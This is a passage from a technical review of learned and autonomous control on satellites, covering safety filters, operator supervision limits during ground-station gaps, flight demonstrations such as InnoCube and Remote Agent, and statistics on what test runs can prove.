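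### When the guarantee fails

The filter needs a correct model of the satellite. If an unmodelled disturbance in the one-axis example accelerates the turn by 0.3 degrees per second squared, the rate settles at 20.6 degrees per second, where the filter's braking just cancels the disturbance. Engineers can correct for this by subtracting the largest disturbance they expect from the allowed acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues mention a filter of this type, but it protects only against disturbances up to the assumed maximum.

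Accurate measurements are just as important. If the gyroscope reads 2 degrees per second too low, a satellite turning at 18 appears to be turning at 16. The filter allows an acceleration of 2 instead of 1, and the true rate can climb to 22 while the telemetry shows 20. The error is in the input, so a better optimisation would not help. The satellite needs a second sensor or a limit with enough margin for the error.

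The actuators must also deliver what the filter commands. In the collision example, a craft 16.4 metres away and closing at 1 metre per second can just stop in time. If a fault halves its braking, it needs 12.8 metres to stop instead of 6.4, and it hits the other craft at about 0.7 metres per second even though the filter commands full braking throughout. Reaction wheels have a similar limit, because a wheel at its top speed cannot absorb any more spin.

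Finally, the constraints must not conflict. If one requires an acceleration of at most 1 and another at least 2, the optimisation has no solution. Attitude constraints can easily conflict, for example when the solar panels must face the Sun and a sensor on the same side must not. *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (2024), a STARS paper, shows a simulated run that broke the constraints on a forbidden pointing zone, communication and battery charge. A conflict is one possible cause. Engineers can prepare for conflicts by ranking the constraints so that the filter drops the least important first, and operators can change that ranking through the STARS interface.

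The problem grows with the number of moving parts. *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) turns ESA's guidelines for close approaches into constraints for a spacecraft that grasps a tumbling object with a robotic arm. It uses separate filters for the craft's position, attitude and arm. Each filter passes its final command to the next, which treats it as fixed. This keeps the calculations small, but an early filter's command could leave a later filter with no safe option. The paper reports safe operation in simulation at various tumbling rates.

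### Has such a filter flown?

Lu and colleagues found only two flight demonstrations of reinforcement learning in the 203 papers they reviewed, one on InnoCube and one on the Astrobee robot. Neither used a barrier-function filter. Astrobee's switch to its normal controller came closer to the methods described here, but the switch was triggered by a large position error rather than a prediction that the next command would be unsafe.

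The review covers only learned controllers, so it would not include a filter that had flown with a conventional controller. Neither the STARS overview nor Meinert and colleagues report a test in orbit. InnoCube would be a good place for a first trial. The filter for its turning rate would need little more than the one-axis calculation for each wheel, and the Safety Cage could stay active behind it. A deliberately low limit, as in a test of the Safety Cage, would force the filter to intervene.

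## Which decisions do operators keep?

Operators still make most of the important decisions, but usually before a run begins or after it ends. They may not hear from a satellite for hours, while a safety filter can check a command in under a millisecond.

### How long a person has to react

If a satellite orbits the Earth in 94 minutes and is in contact with a ground station for 12 of them, operators cannot reach it for the other 82. Many orbits allow no contact with a given station at all, because the Earth turns beneath the satellite. SpIRIT's UHF station had four contact windows a day of about ten minutes each, less than 3% of the day. However they were spaced, at least one gap between them had to last nearly six hours. More ground stations or a relay through other satellites would shorten the gaps, but both cost money.

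An operator can prevent harm only if

time until harm > wait for contact + time to notice and decide + time for the command to take effect.

During a pass there is no wait for contact, but the other two delays can still be too long. At InnoCube's later torque limit, the long-axis wheel could spin the satellite up to the rotation limit of 20 degrees per second in about six seconds. The operators followed experiments on a web dashboard, whose telemetry Djebko and colleagues recorded every two seconds. An operator would have seen about three readings before the satellite reached the rotation limit, so the Safety Cage had to stop experiments even when operators were watching.

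Other faults leave operators plenty of time to respond. A badly retrained cloud detector, for example, can give wrong answers for days without endangering the satellite. A payload that drains the battery falls in between. Edge Node Lite's bus guards against this by limiting how long the payload stays on.

### Live commands and command lists

In LeLaR's first test, on 30 October 2025, the operators could watch how the network behaved live before sending it anything else. The pass lasted from about 10:40 to 10:49. The satellite began its turn about three and a half minutes into the pass and settled two minutes later, which left just over four minutes to watch it hold its attitude. A live test has to fit into a pass, though, and the magnetorquer trial was too long for that.

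With a command list, an experiment can last longer than a pass, but operators can't use the result of one step to decide on the next. InnoCube's existing controller missed the 1° mark in four of the seven turns on its list, and the satellite still started each new turn on schedule. This did no harm because each turn was a separate test. A spacecraft approaching another would need a condition at each step of the list, such as "continue only if the distance is above 50 metres".

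The team capped unattended experiments at 15 minutes, for safety and to save power. Seven turns at two-minute intervals fit into that time, so one approval covered seven manoeuvres. The cap also limits dangers that build up slowly. InnoCube's magnetorquers left about 0.11 A·m² of its unwanted magnetic moment uncancelled. In a magnetic field of 40 microtesla, a typical strength at that height, the largest torque this can cause is

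0.11 × 0.00004 = 0.0000044 newton metres.

Over 900 seconds, that torque could add up to 0.0040 newton metre seconds of momentum to a wheel. The long-axis wheel holds 0.0042 at its speed limit of 700 rpm. The actual amount would be smaller, because the field rarely stays at right angles to the moment, but a run lasting a whole orbit could bring the wheel to its limit. If the software then switched the wheel off, the stored momentum could spin the satellite at up to 24 degrees per second.

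Before the flight, InnoCube's operators also recommended the turn rate of 10 degrees per second above which training penalised the network. In flight, they could loosen the Safety Cage's limits as well as tighten them, and the wheel-speed limits rose after the first test. On a more valuable satellite, it would make sense to let one operator tighten a limit but require a second person's approval to loosen it.

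### The European levels of autonomy

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization's 2008 standard on space segment operability defines four levels of autonomy for carrying out a mission. The examples in the last column are approximate matches, not official ratings.

| Level | What the satellite does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Follows commands from the ground in real time, with limited onboard functions for safety | LeLaR's first test |
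| E2 | Carries out operations planned on the ground, from an onboard schedule | LeLaR's command lists |
| E3 | Adapts its operations to events on board | Edge Node Lite following the Moon |
| E4 | Works towards goals and makes new plans by itself | Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 |

The E4 example, Remote Agent, is the oldest of these. It controlled its probe without human supervision for a combined 24 hours, according to the STARS overview by Hobbs and colleagues.

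The standard rates failure handling separately. At level F1, the satellite isolates the fault, enters a safe state and waits for ground operators. At F2, it restores normal operation and resumes its mission. The Safety Cage belongs at F1 because an operator has to reset the system after a shutdown.

These levels describe how much a satellite may decide, not how engineers produced the software that makes the decisions. Even at E1, an onboard controller drives the reaction wheels between commands, and in LeLaR's first test that controller was a neural network. A low level therefore doesn't mean that learned software has little control over the satellite. The levels also don't cover a satellite that changes the weights of its own neural network.

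### Who could do what in the four trials

| Decision | OrbitAI on OPS-SAT | SpIRIT | Edge Node Lite | LeLaR on InnoCube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the training data | Experimenters chose the sensor readings | A formula ranked the images | The team picked the images by hand | A simulator generated the data on the ground |
| Approving the labels | A program computed them | Weather software, with people for unclear cases | People drew them all | No labels; engineers wrote the reward |
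| Starting the run | Operators | Operators | Operators | Operators, live or by command list |
| Stopping the run | Operators, or the bus by cutting power | Operators during a pass | Operators during a pass, or the bus by cutting power | Operators during a pass, the Safety Cage, or the time limit |
| Restoring the system | Operators, with a spare processor board if needed | Operators, if the old weights were still on board | Operators, with a stored copy of the software | Operators, by resetting and reconfiguring |

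Operators started every run and were responsible for every recovery. Both they and automatic systems could stop a run, which is sensible because operators were rarely in contact with the spacecraft. Operators' control over the labels varied most, from drawing each label themselves to writing a rule and trusting the sensor.

Training a network on the satellite adds the decision whether to start using the new weights. Edge Node Lite retrained its network on 15 December 2025 and first steered with the new weights on 6 January, so the team had three weeks to check them. In online learning, the weights change while the network is in use, so the team has no time to check each update before it takes effect.

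### The operator's screen in STARS

The STARS programme designed its interface for an operator who is "on the loop", meaning one who lets the software act and steps in when necessary, instead of approving each action beforehand as an operator "in the loop" would. Hobbs and colleagues describe a screen that shows the state of the spacecraft, the actions the network recently requested, and the actions the safety filter passed on. The operator chooses which of several trained networks to use, sets the limits that the filter enforces, and can override the network with scripted commands.

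Operators benefit from seeing both the action the network outputs and the action applied after filtering. If the network keeps outputting an acceleration of 3 degrees per second squared and the filter keeps reducing it to 1, the satellite's motion looks normal. Operators can tell only by comparing the two values that the filter is repeatedly making large corrections and that the network may be unsuited to the task.

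The programme also tried to give operators control over priorities. In one study, the team trained networks that let an operator change the weight of each mission goal while they run, for instance to put saving fuel above finishing an inspection quickly. These networks used much less fuel than the standard ones and still inspected well.

Little is known about how well people work with this interface. The designers revised it repeatedly with the engineers and members of the US Space Force, but left studies of its effectiveness to future work. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, recommend testing interfaces with people early, when changes are still easy. Such tests can measure workload and how well operators understand the situation, and let operators rehearse transferring authority to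 and from the software. The aim is calibrated trust, where operators rely on the software about as much as its performance justifies. The paper's flight campaign included thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with attitude-control hardware, but the paper reports no trial of an interface with operators.

It is hard to say how much safety the override adds without knowing how often operators catch faults and how often they stop healthy runs. Researchers could measure both at low cost by showing operators ten-minute recordings of telemetry, the length of a pass, with a fault hidden in some of them. The override can only work during contact, so for most of each day an operator on the loop is reviewing what has already happened.

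### A network that steered for one orbit

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) reports in *AFRL demonstrates neural network control of satellite bus in orbit* that a neural network controlled a CubeSat's orientation "within a single orbit and without human intervention". The laboratory had trained the network by reinforcement learning and sent it to the satellite by radio. In the statement, dated 28 July, the laboratory does not name the satellite, give the exact duration, or explain who or what could have stopped the network.

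The October paper by Hobbs and colleagues probably describes the same flight. Both accounts describe a CubeSat, a network trained by reinforcement learning, and the same two kinds of safety software, though the paper doesn't link the two. If it was the same flight, the network had less direct control than the announcement suggests. The network chose where the satellite should point, and the attitude control system calculated how to turn it there, as on Edge Node Lite. InnoCube would then still be the only satellite in these accounts on which a network commanded the wheels directly.

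The network had to keep a sensor within 30° of a target direction and at least 45° from the Sun. As the Sun neared the target, the network turned the sensor away, and after about 1,250 seconds the sensor was more than 30° from the target. It never came within 45° of the Sun. Turning away was correct because the two requirements conflicted.

A watchdog program called BetterNet also ran on data from this flight. It reads the network's internal values and uses a statistical model fitted to simulations to estimate how likely the network is to meet both requirements. The estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the pointing lapsed. Onboard software could use such a warning to switch controllers, but operators seldom could. With four ten-minute passes a day, a six-minute warning would overlap with a pass only about 4% of the time.

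One correct warning does not show how often the watchdog raises false alarms. Engineers could also have predicted the conflict without it, because they can calculate the Sun's path relative to the target long in advance. A fault that cannot be predicted from geometry, such as a sticking wheel, would be a harder test.

AFRL writes that the flight tested a watchdog and guardrails, its term for runtime assurance, "to ensure mission safety". But both ran in shadow mode, in which software computes what it would do but has no power to do it. They could not have protected this flight, so something else must have, and AFRL does not say what. The results for the guardrails are still to come. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a guardrail at this level, which receives only the chosen directions, can change or replace them but cannot directly enforce limits on torque or turning rate. For that, the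 satellite's builder has to give it access to the lower-level commands.

### 189 approved commands

The US defence company Shield AI developed its Hivemind software to fly aircraft. *Shield AI and Sedaro demonstrate trusted autonomy capabilities on NOVI satellite* (Shield AI, 2026) reports that Hivemind ran on a NOVI Space satellite and balanced imaging tasks, battery charge, pointing and spacecraft health. The satellite led five simulated satellites. In 24 hours, it carried out 189 commands that Hivemind had generated. This comes close to level E4.

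A second program, Sedaro's SAFE, had to approve each command. It predicts a command's effects using a model of the spacecraft and its surroundings. Sedaro's chief executive says this lets operators "validate autonomous decisions before they execute". *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (donmcgee, 2026) reports that the satellite needed no real-time intervention by operators. Both can be true if the operators approved SAFE's rules in advance and SAFE then applied them, but the companies do not explain how the operators and SAFE divided the work.

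Shield AI does not report how many commands SAFE rejected, which is the most important missing number. If SAFE rejected none, the experiment did not show that the check works, and if it rejected hundreds, Hivemind often proposed actions that the satellite should not take. Shield AI also leaves out SAFE's limits, the types of command, and who could end the run. It is unclear whether a learned model produced any of the 189 commands, because "multi-objective optimization" can equally mean conventional planning software. In a separate experiment without Hivemind, SAFE and Sedaro's onboard simulators raised the satellite's rate of starting contact through the Iridium satellite network by 8 percentage points, but the companies do not give the baseline rate.

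### Seventy seconds to choose a picture

Ubotica had shown a simpler form of onboard choice before the demonstration described in SatNews' *Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance* (2026), which is dated 5 November. Ubotica reports that in a July 2025 test with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the CogniSAT-6 satellite tilted forward, photographed the ground 500 kilometres ahead, analysed the picture on board and turned back in time to photograph the best target from above. The first test used this method to avoid clouds. Open Cosmos, which built and operates the satellite, says the whole process takes under 90 seconds.

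A satellite in low orbit covers 500 kilometres of ground in about 70 seconds, so a person could hardly receive the picture, study it and reply in time, even while the satellite is in contact with a ground station. Planning further ahead does not solve the problem, because conditions can change between planning an image on the ground and capturing it (Kacker, 2025, *Spacecraft Autonomy through Computer Vision and Onboard Planning*). A wrong choice usually wastes only one picture.

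Scheduling gives the software more power, because a schedule commits battery charge, storage and pointing time for hours ahead and can displace a picture that a customer has ordered. Operators would therefore want to decide how long a schedule may run, how much charge it may use, and whether their own requests take priority. The two companies' descriptions of the 2025 test focus on its speed and the absence of people, and don't address these decisions. The decisions matter more in FAME, a joint project with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory that Ubotica expected to begin with six spacecraft in summer 2026. A discovery by one satellite would make others turn and look, so a false detection could redirect several at once.

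### How much supervision is worth keeping?

The growth of constellations is the most practical argument for less supervision. ESA cites a forecast of more than 40,000 new satellites within ten years and considers traditional operations unworkable on that scale. If each satellite needed ten minutes of a person's attention a day, 40,000 of them would need more than 800 people working eight-hour shifts. However, fixed rules can handle much of the routine work, such as checking temperatures or booking passes, and engineers can test those rules thoroughly. Learned software also carries a risk, because any flaw in it would be on every satellite that runs it. Operators can reduce that risk by trying each new version on a few satellites first.

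Military planners worry more about jamming. Kuper points out in *US Air Force demonstrates AI control of satellite in orbit* that satellites may have to keep working in a war while an enemy disrupts their links to the ground. A satellite that can only wait for commands would then be useless. But jamming also blocks the command to stop, so operators lose control just when the software has the most freedom. If losing contact automatically gives the software more authority, an attacker can trigger that change by jamming the link. It would be safer for operators to set limits beforehand that stay the same or become stricter when contact is lost.

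Distance is the strongest reason for making decisions onboard, though not necessarily for using machine learning to make them. A signal takes between about 6 and 45 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so nobody on Earth can steer a landing there. Hobbs and colleagues note that in 2021 the Perseverance rover landed within 5 metres of its target by comparing the terrain with a map. They also describe AEGIS, software that has chosen targets for instruments on Mars rovers since 2009, following objectives that scientists specify. The scientists still decide what is worth studying, a decision that can wait for a signal from Earth, and let the rover choose individual rocks.

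People, however, are still much better than onboard software at explaining failures that nobody foresaw. No onboard program would have found Edge Node Lite's wrong control gain, and the Astrobee team still cannot say for certain why its first docking failed. People can investigate such failures afterwards from recordings, without watching live, as long as the spacecraft survives and has recorded enough to explain what happened.

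Accountability is partly a legal matter. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space and requires them to authorise and continuously supervise private missions. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state pays for damage to another state's satellite in orbit only if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault. Fault is hard to establish when a network selected the manoeuvre and nobody can explain why. However, supervision need not involve live control. In STARS, an autonomous system acts within limits set by the person who delegated authority to it. If the operator approves written limits and the satellite logs every command, investigators can ask whether the limits were reasonable and whether the software stayed within them.

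The risk of collision justifies the closest supervision, because a crash can destroy two spacecraft and leave debris that threatens others. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that early experiments concentrated on attitude control partly because it is safer to test. In the last metres of an approach, however, a person on the ground reacts too slowly to help, so an onboard filter or backup controller offers better protection. Operators can still decide whether to begin that approach, because the craft can wait at a safe distance for the next pass while they check its sensors, its fuel and the other craft's motion.

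## What can a flying testbed prove, and what carries over to other missions?

Before operators give a learned program any control over an expensive spacecraft, they need reason to expect it to behave there as it did in tests. Ground tests are cheap and repeatable, and engineers can examine the hardware afterwards. A flight tests the program in the real environment, but a small satellite allows only a few runs, and nobody can inspect it when something breaks.

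### What the ground tests caught

The power failure during training on Edge Node Lite's engineering model shows that a more demanding test can still miss a fault. The team's earlier stress test had used more power on average, but the fault appeared only when they ran the actual training program on flight-like hardware.

Lupu and colleagues also found that compressing files while recording them risked losing data. With this compression on, the recording software needed about ten minutes to close a 5 GB file. The payload normally stays on for less than an hour, and a file that isn't closed properly is hard to recover. The team turned this compression off and compressed the files later, before sending them down.

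The Aerospace Corporation tested storage drives in a proton beam in August 2022, to choose one for low orbit. Seven drives of four models spent about eight hours in the beam altogether, while small computers kept writing data to them, reading it back and comparing the two. The drives often stopped responding until someone switched the computer off and on again. This happened a tenth as often with the Western Digital drives as with the others, and one drive from another maker failed permanently. For the Western Digital model, the engineers predicted about 0.5 such interruptions and 0.05 permanent failures a year in a 500 km orbit. The chance of a permanent failure within two years is then

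1 − e^(−0.05 × 2) = 0.095, or about 10%.

The flight could hardly check these predictions, because the drive ran for only about 45 hours in its first year. If interruptions happen only while a drive is running, the expected number was

0.5 × 45 / 8,760 = 0.0026.

Even a drive with an interruption rate a hundred times higher would have had a 77% chance of getting through the year without one. The engineers learned much more from eight hours in the beam, but they did not fully test the effect of accumulated radiation and could not measure whether the drives were prone to latch-up.

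For InnoCube, Djebko and colleagues measured sensor errors with an engineering model in a vacuum chamber. The cooling equipment vibrated and produced magnetic interference, so they switched it off once the model was cold and recorded the sensors while it warmed up. They kept the readings from −3.55 to 15.6 °C, the temperature range in orbit, and cut them into 60-second pieces, each standing for one manoeuvre. The average error of a piece gave its bias, and the remaining scatter gave the noise. During training, the simulator drew one bias for each manoeuvre and new noise at every step:

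simulated reading = true value + bias + noise.

The network thus practised with errors measured on the same type of hardware, though not yet on the satellite itself.

### What appeared only in orbit

InnoCube's team re-estimated the gyroscope bias from flight telemetry and found an error of 0.76 degrees per second about one axis. Without a correction, the computed attitude would have been off by 76 degrees after 100 seconds. The new estimate replaced the earlier calibration.

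The same calculation measured the satellite's unexpected magnetism. The team took telemetry from periods without actuator commands and looked for the bias and the magnetic moment μ that best explained how the rotation changed:

I(dω/dt) + ω × (Iω) = μ × B.

Here I describes how the satellite's mass is distributed, ω is the turning rate corrected for the bias, and B is the Earth's magnetic field. To check the method, the team switched on the magnetorquers one at a time. Each should have added about 0.35 A·m², and the calculation gave values between 0.31 and 0.39.

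A ground test could probably have found this problem, unless the satellite became magnetised later. A magnetic moment of 0.46 A·m² produces a field of about 0.7 microtesla half a metre away along its axis. That is more than 1% of the Earth's field, and a good magnetometer can measure it in a laboratory.

The reaction wheels' behavior was only partly a surprise, because the team knew before launch that the wheel-speed readings were unreliable below 350 rpm. In flight, on 15 December 2025, one reading jumped by about 185 rpm while the satellite's attitude stayed the same. A real change of that size would have changed the satellite's rotation rate by at least 1.5 degrees per second, so the reading must have been false.

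The simulation did not include the wheels' start-up delays. Once switched on, a wheel did not respond to commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds, so one could start turning while the other two stood still. Djebko and colleagues do not identify the cause, and it is unclear whether a bench test would have shown the delays.

Edge Node Lite's thermal pictures had streaks, which the team attributes to the Sun crossing the camera's view during turns. The camera can correct for its own noise by closing a shutter, recording the pattern that remains and subtracting it from later pictures. Doing this more often reduced the streaks only modestly. Training the network on pictures from orbit helped, because those pictures contained the streaks.

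A flight can also show that a problem is less serious than engineers feared. InnoCube's engineers had feared that the satellite might turn so that its antenna could not reach the ground station. In orbit, the radio link was stronger than expected, and the satellite's orientation never became a major problem for communication.

### A deadlock after thousands of clean runs

In an older example, ground tests missed a fault in the Remote Agent software on Deep Space 1. Its planner turned goals into a schedule, its executive carried it out, and a diagnostic program looked for faults by comparing sensor readings with hand-written models of the spacecraft. Remote Agent contained no trained network, but like a learned controller, it could respond to more situations than anyone could test.

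Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe six months of formal testing. The most realistic test benches were in demand and ran no faster than real time, so the team did most of the work on simpler ones:

| Test platform | Greatest speed | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unix workstations | 35 times real time | 269 of the planner, repeated for six releases |
| Processor boards with a simple simulator | 7 times real time | More than 300, repeated for six releases |
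| Flight-type processor with Deep Space 1's flight software | Real time | 10, run once |
| Bench with spare flight hardware | Real time | 10, repeated for two releases |
| Most realistic Deep Space 1 testbed | Real time | 2, on the final release |

The project's managers required protection as well as tests. A single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, could disable Remote Agent completely. The team ran a script that deliberately used too much memory, processor time or downlink to see what would happen if the software did so. Specialists for each part of the spacecraft reviewed the commands that Remote Agent issued in ordinary test runs.

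As the flight approached, the managers also became more reluctant to accept changes. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including 6 of the last 10. Because every repair produced a less-tested version, it was often safer to avoid a known bug than to fix it.

Remote Agent took control on 17 May 1999. About 20 hours later, the operators saw that it had failed to switch off the ion engine. Two threads, parts of a program that run side by side, were each waiting for a signal from the other. The cause was a gap in the code that another thread could enter at the wrong moment. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe the same kind of error in another part of the executive:

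1. A thread checks for new events and finds none, so it decides to sleep.
2. Before it falls asleep, another thread signals a new event.
3. The first thread goes to sleep anyway and misses the signal that should have woken it.

The fix is to put both the check and the decision to sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt. The error is rare because the signal has to arrive within a very short interval. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a news release from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports about 3,000 runs on Earth without the error.

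Another kind of ground test, model checking, could have found the flight error. A model checker is a program that tries every order in which threads can act. In 1997 Havelund and colleagues applied one to a part of the executive other than the code that later failed in flight. They found five errors, one of which had the same form as the flight error. Translating about 3,000 lines of code into a simplified 500-line model took 12 person-weeks, but each check then took at most 20 seconds.

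The team found the cause on the day of the failure, wrote a repair and prepared a new six-hour test overnight. The project's managers approved the new test but rejected the repair because it had not been tested enough. They judged that the deadlock was unlikely to recur within six hours, and the team had a procedure ready in case it did.

Another fault appeared in the second run, on 21 May. A message about the ion engine never reached Remote Agent, so the software's record of the engine's state was wrong. The error did no harm, and nobody determined why the message was lost.

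Bernard and colleagues report that the two runs met all of the experiment's objectives. Yet Garret (2012) calls the experiment a technological success but "a political disaster" in *The Remote Agent Experiment*, and notes that no interplanetary spacecraft had been under fully autonomous control since. Meeting the test objectives evidently did not persuade managers to rely on the software.

### An experiment that became routine

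The Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment on Earth Observing-1 became a standard capability of the mission after several months in operation. JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* dates the experiment's work on board from January 2004 and describes software that detected scientific events on the Earth and responded to them. *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment* (Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, 2005) lists programs for analysing data, planning and carrying out plans. When the analysis found something of interest in an image, the planner could therefore schedule a response without waiting for commands from the ground.

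Earth Observing-1 was already well past its one-year primary mission when this work began, so losing it would have mattered less. Deep Space 1, by contrast, had an asteroid encounter two months after Remote Agent's test, and its managers limited the test partly to protect that encounter. Remote Agent also ran for only 35 hours, whereas Earth Observing-1's operators could watch their software in actual use for months. Such a record is good evidence for continuing to use the software on the same satellite, where the hardware, task and operators stay the same, but weaker evidence for using it elsewhere.

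### What twelve runs without a loss can show

Edge Node Lite's team ran 12 experiments in about a year and did not lose the satellite. Suppose that every experiment has the same probability p of destroying the craft, and that the result of one does not affect the next. The probability of 12 experiments without a loss is then

(1 − p)¹².

The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p for which such a record would occur only 5% of the time:

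(1 − p)¹² = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 0.22.

The record is therefore compatible with a loss rate of up to about 22% per experiment, though this doesn't make 22% likely. Even at a rate of 5.6%, a satellite would survive 12 experiments only half the time, so the record is weak evidence about which of these rates is closer to the truth.

The same formula gives these limits for other records:

| Record | Clean runs | 95% upper limit per run |
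|---|---|---|
| Edge Node Lite, Moon-tracking runs that produced data | 6 | 39% |
| Edge Node Lite, all experiments | 12 | 22% |
| OPS-SAT, all experiments | 285 | 1.0% |
| Remote Agent, ground runs without the deadlock | about 3,000 | 0.1% |

Only the six tracking runs are relevant to a network that influences pointing, because the other experiments, such as training in orbit or labelling stored pictures, could hardly have endangered the satellite by disturbing its attitude.

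Remote Agent shows how misleading such a limit can be. After 3,000 clean runs, the formula gives an upper limit of one deadlock in 1,000 runs, yet the first run in flight deadlocked. This could have been bad luck, but Havelund and colleagues report that testers had not anticipated the conditions that led to it. The formula does not apply if the flight differs from the tests in ways that affect the chance of failure, however many tests there are.

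Runs on one satellite may not be independent. They share the same wiring, software and operators, so 12 runs of a program with a rare timing error can all succeed because those shared conditions never trigger it. Runs on one satellite also can't show how it differs from a supposedly identical twin.

Even a limit of 1% would be too high for routine use. A spacecraft that ran a 1% risk of loss every day would have a 2.6% chance of surviving a year. With a daily risk of 0.01%, it would have an 83% chance of surviving five years, but proving such a low rate from test runs alone would take about 30,000 runs without a loss. Operators therefore have to rely mainly on an explanation of why a failure could not destroy the craft. For Edge Node Lite, that explanation is fairly strong because of the satellite's physical design and layered safeguards, and the 12 runs add little to it.

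### How a valuable mission differs

Low orbit is a milder environment than much of space. Lupu and colleagues attribute the intact files on their drive to its design, the relatively benign radiation in low orbit, and the short time the payload was switched on. They also saw no sign that radiation had disturbed the computer. A deep-space probe has little protection from the Earth's magnetic field and may need to run its computer continuously. If radiation there interrupted the drive ten times as often as the ground tests predicted for low orbit, the drive would stop about five times a year. The spacecraft would have to detect each stop and restart the computer. Radiation also causes problems in low orbit. ESA's list of OPS-SAT publications includes a 2024 paper on recovering from radiation-induced faults in flash memory.

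Temperature is another difference. Edge Node Lite passes over each place at nearly the same local time, so it heats and cools in similar cycles throughout the year. Its first training in orbit took place in the Earth's shadow, while the satellite was cooling. A good result there doesn't show how the computer would perform during hours of training in full sunlight.

Short runs can also miss faults that take time to develop. A program may slowly fill its memory, a sensor's bias may drift, or two threads may run for many hours before their timing causes a deadlock. Remote Agent's deadlock appeared after about 20 hours. InnoCube's unsupervised experiments ended after 15 minutes, and Edge Node Lite usually lost power within the hour. These limits protected the satellites, but restarting the software for each run also cleared errors that would have accumulated in continuous use.

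Selective reporting makes controllers look more reliable than they are. Suppose ten teams each fly five runs of a controller that fails one run in five. The chance that a team sees no failure is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so about three of the ten would have a perfect record by luck. If only those three published, readers would see 15 successes and no failures. Lupu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by listing their failed tracking attempts. Bernard and colleagues went further by publishing counts of all 580 problem reports from Remote Agent's development. Such disclosure doesn't account for missions missing from the record, because teams whose satellites fail early may have nothing to publish.

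An expensive mission may also lack the features that made failure harmless on the testbeds, especially the ability to tumble without running out of power. Engineers can include spare computers and separate power switches if they accept the extra mass and cost, but they may be unable to make a large telescope or a distant probe safe in every attitude.

Evidence of failure carries over to other missions better than evidence of success. If a program deadlocks even once, engineers on any mission that uses the same code should fix it. InnoCube's wheels started late, which is a reason to include random delays in the next simulator, even one for a different satellite. But InnoCube's accurate pointing depended on its own wheels, sensors and limits, so another mission would need to measure its own pointing accuracy.

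### Approving a model that changes

Space agencies commonly rate a technology on a scale of nine readiness levels, from a basic principle at level 1 to successful use on a real mission at level 9. A rating applies to a particular design in a particular environment, so an attitude controller that has worked on a CubeSat in low orbit is not automatically at level 9 for a probe to Jupiter. Retraining also complicates the rating, because it changes the behaviour while the computer and the program stay the same.

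*Advancing AI Reliability for Space Missions through Machine Learning Operations* (Bonham-Carter, Pascual and colleagues, 2025) points to two proposed scales that address such concerns, one for machine learning in general and one for trusted autonomy in space. With either scale, operators must still choose between testing every new set of weights as a new version and approving the retraining method together with limits on what the model may do.

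Mission Persistence, a CubeSat that the Canadian company Mission Control planned to launch in 2025, takes the first approach. Engineers retrain its image classifiers on the ground with pictures from orbit and send up only the parts of the weights that have changed. Every new model has to go through these checks before it can fly:

| Check | What the engineers examine |
|---|---|
| Similar data | Whether the training images match the satellite's in resolution, altitude and viewing direction |
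| Complete data | Whether the training set contains every class the satellite must recognise |
| Accuracy | Whether the model gets at least 70% right on labelled images |
| Change of satellite | How it performs on pictures from another satellite with the same type of camera |
| Repeated retraining | Whether accuracy levels off above 70% as new blocks of data arrive |
| Hardware | Whether it runs on a representative computer with the latest flight software |

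To test repeated retraining, engineers train the model on the first n blocks of data and test it on block n + 1, as if that block had just arrived from orbit. This is better than mixing all the images together because the test data always comes after the training data. But the listed checks do not require a new model to be better than the one it replaces. A model with 71% accuracy could pass even if the old one had 85%, so the team would need to compare both on the same recent images.

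Retraining is meant to correct what statisticians call covariate shift. If X is an image and Y its correct label, this means that

P(X) before launch ≠ P(X) in orbit, but P(Y | X) stays the same.

The satellite takes a different mix of images from the one in the training set, but a given image should still get the same label. Bonham-Carter and colleagues planned to compare updated models with unchanged ones over a year of operations. Unlike a single update, that would show whether regular retraining helps.

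These checks work because the training happens on the ground. When a satellite trains its own model, engineers can either download the exact weights and test them, or have the satellite run a stored test set and report the score. In online learning, there isn't time to do either between updates. By the standards of Deep Space 1's review board, every update would count as a change to software that had already passed its tests.

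Djebko and colleagues report that the Machine Learning Handbook of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization recommends a safety cage like InnoCube's, which fits the second approach, approving limits. The handbook gives guidance and, unlike a standard, is not binding. Because that cage does not depend on how the controller works, operators could replace the network without approving the cage again, as long as the satellite and its limits stayed the same.

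Safety limits on a learning system can protect only against dangers that their designers foresaw, and they do not check how well the system does its job. For example, a retrained cloud detector could delete every good picture without breaking any limit on the satellite's motion, so a mission that depends on the pictures also needs to test the detector's accuracy.

### OPS-SAT's record and its successors

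OPS-SAT hosted 285 experiments before its re-entry in May 2024, by far the most of any of these testbeds. The teams came from 19 countries according to *OPS-SAT-1 re-entry data* (Oerther, 2025) and from 26 according to ESA. ESA also says that much larger missions already use some of the software tested on OPS-SAT. This reuse is a more practical measure of what carries over than the number of experiments, though ESA does not say how much of the software involved machine learning.

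The satellite was still useful in its last days, when a failure would have lost the operators little. With 48 hours remaining, the Croatian company Protostar Labs reconfigured the satellite's programmable chips in flight. ESA describes this as a high-risk procedure that can normally take months, but the team did it within a few days. The Greek company Hellenic Aerospace Industry completed the final experiment 24 hours before contact ended.

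Oerther's team had expected the satellite to heat up and spin during re-entry as the air grew denser. It began to spin and then steadied itself, but telemetry from the last contact, over Australia, showed very little heating inside.

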